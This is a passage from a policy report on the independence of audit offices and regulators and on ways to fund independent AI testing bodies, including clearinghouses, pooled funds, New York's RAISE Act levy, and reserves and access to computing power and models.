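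An office that reported being less than "fully free" in the survey may have suffered anything from a minor delay to a severe cut. The offices also assessed themselves, and some may have reported interference because they wanted more money or denied it because they feared the government. The survey doesn't establish that any government interfered because of a particular audit finding.

A newer OECD report, which still relies on the 2023 survey, finds that laws often guarantee independence but governments apply them unevenly. Interviewees for the OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions* raised concerns about governments helping to set the budgets and work programmes of the offices that audit them. IDI's *Global Project on SAI Independence* (2025) likewise concludes that good laws often fail to shield auditors from political pressure, and that auditors'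 relations with courts, legislatures, the media and civil society matter a great deal.

### Does legal independence predict actual independence?

Hanretty and Koop statistically tested the link between independence in law and in practice, using the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. The regulators covered seven fields, including competition, energy and medicines.

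Political interference couldn't be observed directly, so the study used two substitutes. Turnover was one divided by the average number of years a chief executive served. Political vulnerability was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. The independence score was one minus the average of the two, after both were put on a common scale. An agency therefore scored as more independent if its chief executives served long terms and stayed on after changes of government.

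The measure of legal independence comes from a statistical model that gives more weight to legal protections that more clearly separate agencies with strong legal independence from those with little.

| Legal question | Weight |
|---|---|
| May the head hold other public offices? | 1.52 |
| Does the head serve a fixed term? | 1.16 |
| Can the government dismiss the head? | 0.58 |
| Must the agency report to the executive? | 0.36 |
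| Who controls the budget? | 0.16 |
| Where does the money come from? | 0.13 |
| Who controls staffing? | 0.13 |

The low weights for money and staff mean that knowing who funds an agency is little help in predicting its other legal protections. They do not show that money and staff matter little in practice. Because the index barely counts budget control, the study can't show whether a protected budget makes an agency more independent.

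Legal independence predicted actual independence, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in legal protection was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in the score for actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with a rise of about 0.5. Greece's financial regulator would have needed one of the strongest statutes in the sample and a rule of law as strong as Norway's to match its German counterpart.

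The result is fragile. The correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03 without adjustment for differences between countries. When Hanretty and Koop extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months, the effect of legal independence was no longer statistically significant at the usual levels. Hungary's Council was outside their sample, but its removal came about seven months after the election, so a six-month window would have missed it.

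Long service is also ambiguous, since an agency head may survive by pleasing every government. Hanretty and Koop therefore looked at the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen worked at agencies where no change of government had led to a new head within six months, and the careers of the others did not suggest obedience. One of them, Valfrid Paulsson of Sweden's environmental agency, had successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river. This makes subservience a less likely explanation for the longest careers, but heads who served for less time may still have been quietly cautious.

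An agency head can also leave over funding without being dismissed. Steen Gade, the director of Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a change of government because he believed ministers wanted to deprive environmental work of funds. His resignation appears in the study as turnover.

### Were the cuts punishment?

A watchdog's budget might have been cut even if it had not criticised the government. The best available check is to compare it with similar bodies that did not criticise. In Hungary, the Council lost nearly 99 per cent of its budget while the government planned to cut running costs by 5 per cent, so punishment or general hostility to checks is a much more likely motive than saving money. In Canada, Page's office was treated the same as the rest of the Library, so saving money remains a serious possibility. At the Pentagon's weapons testing office, the Secretary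 cut most of the staff while Congress kept funding almost level, so comparing budgets alone would have missed the staff cuts.

An untouched budget does not prove that a watchdog is independent. Suppose a government funds ten watchdogs. Two criticise it sharply and lose half their money, while the other eight soften their reports to avoid cuts. A count of budget cuts would suggest that eight of them were free from interference, though the government had influenced all ten.

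A watchdog can also influence the government. Kopits notes that a government may abandon a misleading forecast because it expects the watchdog to expose it. The watchdog then has nothing to criticise, and its mild report looks the same as one from a watchdog that is afraid to criticise. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the watchdog.

### What would show self-censorship

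Researchers would need evidence from inside these bodies, or a pattern in their work that follows the budget calendar.

| Evidence | Pattern that would suggest self-censorship | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and final reports | Criticism disappears although the facts have not changed | A reviewer found an error |
| Forecasts and later results | Forecasts flatter the government mainly when funding is due for renewal | Unexpected economic shocks in those years |
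| Work plans | Staff drop sensitive subjects after a threat to the budget | Too few specialists |
| Anonymous staff surveys | Staff say they avoid subjects that might cost the body money | Disputes with managers |
| Records of contact with ministers | Conclusions soften soon after a meeting | Officials supplied better data |

Some of these records already exist. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) included a log of the office's substantive contacts with Treasury ministers and their advisers since March. Researchers can use the log to decide which drafts to compare, though it can't show what someone left unsaid.

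Forecasts are particularly useful because anyone can check them against what happened. But a watchdog that renegotiates its budget every three years would have only five renewals in fifteen years, too few to tell caution from bad luck. Researchers would have to combine data from many countries, preferably with renewals in different years, so that a single recession could not produce the pattern.

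An AI testing body's reports are harder to check in this way, because outsiders rarely have the same version of the model. Drafts and work plans would be better evidence, and Britain's AI Security Institute already prepares both before it tests a model. An outside reviewer with security clearance could compare those documents with the published report and ask why any planned test or finding was missing.

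## Proposals for funding AI testing

An outside reviewer who compares a testing body's drafts with its published reports can detect interference only after it has happened. Most proposals for funding AI tests are meant to prevent interference by separating the people who pay for a test from those who direct it.

At present, AI companies often pay for their own testing. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled who should fund these outsiders. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American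 Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, 20 times the American AI center's annual grant, and could buy a great deal of testing, but the company being tested is paying for it.

### The clearinghouse plan

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a new federal clearinghouse between AI developers and their auditors. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support a group of private auditing firms. The clearinghouse would accredit the firms against minimum standards and choose which firm audited each developer.

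The last step matters most because it prevents developers and auditors from choosing each other. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year, and a developer that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one. The plan goes further than the financial auditing system the memo compares it to, in which a supervisory board oversees accounting firms but American companies still pick which firm audits them. The memo also calls for steady funding for firms new to the field. Without it, a few large consultancies might be the only ones able to hire specialists before their first audit.

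Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because of recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. They expect neutral technical oversight by such agencies to weaken, and want Congress to have federal agencies oversee private auditors instead. This would make it harder for the White House to stop a particular test. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, and a president who could replace its head could influence the accreditation rules and the assignments. If ten firms shared 20 audits a year, each would usually get two. A firm that lost both after a harsh report would lose all its income from the scheme, and the other nine would see that they risked the same.

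The plan's weakest point is that developers can choose not to join. A developer that expected a bad result would have little reason to join unless its customers or the law gave it one. None of the four main recommendations, which cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment, gives auditors a right to publish, so the legislation or the audit contracts would have to provide it.

### A pooled fund with two years' money in advance

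*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent team inside each leading developer. Its members would have the same access as employees and could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. All participating developers would pay into one fund, administered by an independent body, so that no company would directly pay the people who supervised it.

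That body would have five to seven members and would not test models. It would judge each company's published account of who can stop a dangerous system, and publish its reasons together with the company's reply. Several rules would protect it from its funders:

- No contributor could supply more than 20 per cent of its money.
- Contributors would have to commit two years of funding before it published its first judgement.
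- Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- Funders could not see a judgement early, except one about themselves.

The advance commitment would prevent a company that disliked the first judgement from cutting the following year's budget in retaliation. However, the body would update its judgements every six months, and after about four rounds it would have to ask the same companies for more money.

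Rosenbacke and colleagues call the contribution a levy, but only participants would pay it. They acknowledge that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad, and that lasting supervision will need a law. Their evidence is mainly comparisons with older institutions, which they treat as illustrations, not proof. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

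One of their examples counts against relying too heavily on secure funding. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

### How New York will pay for its oversight office

New York has already passed a compulsory levy as part of its AI safety law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build the most advanced models must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A company may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid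 its share.

The state's Department of Financial Services calculates the companies' bills and receives the money. The new oversight office is part of the department, and its head reports to the department's superintendent. The companies therefore have no say over the office's work, but the office is not financially independent of the department.

The law does not specify whether the shares should be equal or depend on revenue, and it sets no ceiling on the total. If a company fails to pay, the office can hold a hearing and charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It is unclear whether this doubles the debt or only recovers it. The penalty for not filing a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, but there is no daily penalty for not paying an assessment.

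The same department charges cryptocurrency companies for their supervision. Its proposal for that charge gave no expected amounts and based the bills on the department's own operating costs, according to Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*. Markets Media reports that the department lacked the power to charge these companies when it began regulating them in 2015, but the AI office will have that power from the day the law takes effect. In a federal precedent, the Department of the Treasury's *Assessment of Fees on Large Bank Holding Companies and Nonbank Financial Companies* set out how large banks would cover all the expenses of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Like an AI testing body, that office produces findings rather than rulings.

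New York's levy pays for supervision, which is mostly receiving and reviewing companies' reports. A new center at Binghamton University will evaluate the systems themselves, and it has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If spread over five years, for example, that would be $11 million a year, about the same as the American center's grant. Unlike the levy, the Binghamton center's funding does not renew automatically.

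The office can also tell the public little about particular companies. Starting in 2028, it must publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines information about incidents. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

The levy's main weakness is legal. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's law as a possible prime target. If Congress or a court invalidated the law, the office would lose both its duties and its income.

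### Amodei's plan and other designs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei sets out principles for AI legislation. He argues that the risks depend heavily on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a dangerous model. The principles include mandatory testing and auditing by a government agency or by outsiders with a government licence, but he does not appear to say who would pay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises all five principles and mentions no source of funding. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary by thezvi, notes that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum, so lawmakers could add a levy without contradicting him.

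Under Anthropic's earlier proposals, the developer would apparently pay for testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would require each developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder reports that this evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, presumably apart from the evaluation. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. The arrangement resembles the clearinghouse, except that participation would be compulsory.

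Other proposals rely more on markets. An August article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill that would license private verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version in which companies gain legal clarity by taking part. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggested in a January article in Fortune (2026) that business customers and insurers could demand audits without a new law. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run a pooled fund for outside assessors. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* favours public money for a research centre that could compete with companies for staff.

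| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Publication | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | No payer named | The government, through its own testers or its licences | Companies would have to disclose serious incidents | The budget |
| Licensed verifiers | Probably the developer | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Would depend on the licence | Verifiers compete for the companies they judge |
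| Audits for customers and insurers | The developer, to win business or cover | Developer, customer or insurer | The customer or insurer may be the only reader | Buyers care about their own losses more than the public's |
| Non-profit pooled fund | Voluntary contributors | The fund, under published criteria | Would depend on the fund's terms | Contributors can leave |
| National AI laboratory | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department, as sponsor | Would depend on the contract | The department could end or narrow the contract |

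The laboratory would sit outside civil service pay scales, a constraint the levies would leave in place. But a hostile department could end the contract quickly, as Hegseth did with the weapons testing office's contractors.

### Objections to a levy

Critics of AI regulation argue that it favours established companies. The American Conservative warns that only wealthy companies could meet the requirements of Amodei's proposals as a whole. Whether a levy favours established companies depends on its formula. Suppose an office costs $10 million a year and five companies pay equal shares. Each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million but 0.004 per cent for one with $50 billion. Making shares proportional to revenue would remove this difference, and a threshold like New York's would exempt start-ups. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that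 the other costs of oversight, such as preparing documents, would still fall more heavily on smaller companies.

Revenue is an imperfect basis for a levy. A developer that lets anyone download its models may earn little from them, yet testers may need to examine those models with particular care because nobody can recall them. Companies that sell access to their models would then pay for tests of a competitor's product, and might reasonably object. But a levy based on the computing power used in training would lead to disputes about how to measure it.

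Another objection is that an office that can bill companies for everything it spends has less reason to economise, and the companies cannot refuse to pay. Lawmakers could answer this by approving the total each year and using the levy formula to divide it among the companies, much as a commission of British MPs considers the audit office's budget. But the legislature could then punish an unwelcome report by cutting the office's budget. A spending ceiling set for several years would be a reasonable compromise. The levy would be a small expense for the largest companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and $100 million is about 0.02 per cent of that.

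Competitors that jointly pay for testing might use the arrangement to exclude rivals, which could break competition law. The proposal in Tech Policy Press addresses this by giving control of the pooled funds to a non-profit organisation with input from civil society. A statutory levy mostly avoids the problem because the companies do not have to make any agreement with each other.

The most basic objection to a levy on AI companies is that industry money always brings influence. *Signals in the Noise* concludes that sustained funding from outside the industry would do more than any other structural change to support independent monitoring of AI, and suggests starting with philanthropy. A compulsory levy gives a company less influence than a gift does, because the company cannot legally withdraw it. Studies of the fees drug companies pay regulators also provide little evidence that paying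 buys approval, though an AI levy would depend on far fewer companies. Replacing industry money with taxes would remove the companies' influence but increase the government's, which would be worse in a country where ministers or presidents are more likely than companies to apply pressure.

### A $100 million budget with five payers

The figures in this example are illustrative. A testing body spends $100 million a year and is funded by five developers, each paying 0.1 per cent of its revenue. Their payments are $40 million, $25 million, $20 million, $10 million and $5 million. The body also holds a reserve of $50 million, or half a year's spending.

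If the largest payer stops paying, the body's income falls to $60 million a year, $40 million less than it spends. The reserve covers that gap for 15 months. After that, the body must cut its spending by 40 per cent or find the money elsewhere.

The testing body could ask the other four companies to fill the gap, but their bills would rise by two-thirds. The company that used to pay $25 million would then pay about $41.7 million, and losing it would be as dangerous as losing the first one.

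If a treasury guarantee covers the whole shortfall immediately, the body keeps its full budget and its reserve, and taxpayers supply 40 per cent of its income. If the guarantee applies only after the reserve runs out, taxpayers pay $30 million over two years, which is the $80 million shortfall minus the $50 million reserve.

| Arrangement | Yearly gap if the largest payer stops | How long full spending can continue |
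|---|---|---|
| No reserve | $40 million | No time at all |
| Reserve of half a year's spending | $40 million | 15 months |
| Same reserve, each payer limited to $20 million and investors supplying the other $25 million | $20 million | 30 months |
| Two years' spending already in the bank | $40 million | 5 years |
| Treasury guarantee from the first day | None | As long as the treasury pays |

The third row applies the 20 per cent limit from *Who Can Say No?* and its idea of charging investors as well as developers. Without the investors, each of the five developers would have to pay $20 million, four times the smallest company's original bill. The fourth row assumes that contributors have already deposited the money. Promises to pay later would be worth much less if the largest contributor broke its promise.

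Whether the payment is compulsory matters as much as the reserve. Under a compulsory levy, the company owes the missing $40 million as a debt, and the reserve only has to last until the body collects it. A fifteen-month reserve might be enough, given that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went 11 months without requesting money before a court order led to a payment. Under a voluntary scheme, the company owes nothing, so the reserve only delays the cut.

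If the guarantee makes taxpayers cover every missing payment, the other four companies have less reason to pay, so the treasury would need to recover the debt with a penalty. The guarantee would also give influence to whoever could delay the money. A US guarantee that depended on an annual vote and release by the White House budget office would expose the body to the same pressure as an ordinary appropriation. To avoid this, Congress would have to approve the money in advance and exempt it from that office's control.

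Even the strongest version protects only one of the body's five resources, its money. That money can pay for staff, but a parent department could still freeze hiring, and companies could still outbid the body for specialists. It can also pay for computing power, but the owner of the computers could give other users priority. Model access and permission to publish remain unprotected. The largest developer could pay its $40 million on time every year and still refuse to give the body access to its next model.

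### Computing power and model access

Governments could protect a testing body's access to computing power by reserving hours for it on a public supercomputer. The body would then not depend on free credits that a company can withdraw. The reservation would have to be binding, or a ministry could reassign the hours to other work, such as weather forecasting.

Some lawmakers have suggested moving the American AI center to the Department of Energy, which could improve its access to powerful computers. But Transformer reports that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the center might become part of a department that partners with the companies the center tests.

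Public computers also can't run every test. They can run models that anyone can download, along with the simulated networks and scoring tools that testers use. Most leading American models run only on computers that their developers own or rent, because the developers do not release the weights. Suppose a testing body needs $20 million of computing a year, $12 million of it for these models. A public supercomputer could cover at most the other $8 million. The body would have to spend the $12 million with the companies it was testing or accept credits from them.

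If a levy on the same companies funded the body, part of their money would return to them as payment for computing. It would be simpler to require each developer to supply a fixed amount of computing for tests of its own models, in addition to paying its share of the levy. The computing would then be a legal obligation instead of a gift. A government could also demand a model's weights and run the model itself, as the European Commission can, but it would need very good security and enough advanced processors.

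Late access to models also wastes money. If a quarter of the $100 million budget pays for tests before release, and a developer delivers its model two weeks late, the body spends almost $1 million while its pre-release testers wait. They can do other work in the meantime, but they cannot recover the lost days if the release date stays the same. Under a voluntary agreement, the body bears this cost, whereas a law could make the developer pay it or delay the release.

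New York's law is a useful model because it makes payment a condition of operating in the state. Legislators could make access for testers a condition too. H.R. 9363, by contrast, would keep access voluntary, while the regulator that British MPs have proposed could delay or ban a release. Outside the United States, neither kind of law could override an American order to keep a model in the United States.

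Testers also need to talk to the people who built the model. According to CNBC, OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that it remained committed to working with outside assessors. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A levy can fund an evaluator who works in the company's office, but employees will answer candidly only if doing so does not put their jobs at risk. Anthropic's June framework includes protection for whistleblowers, and a testing law could extend that protection to employees who answer an evaluator's ordinary questions.
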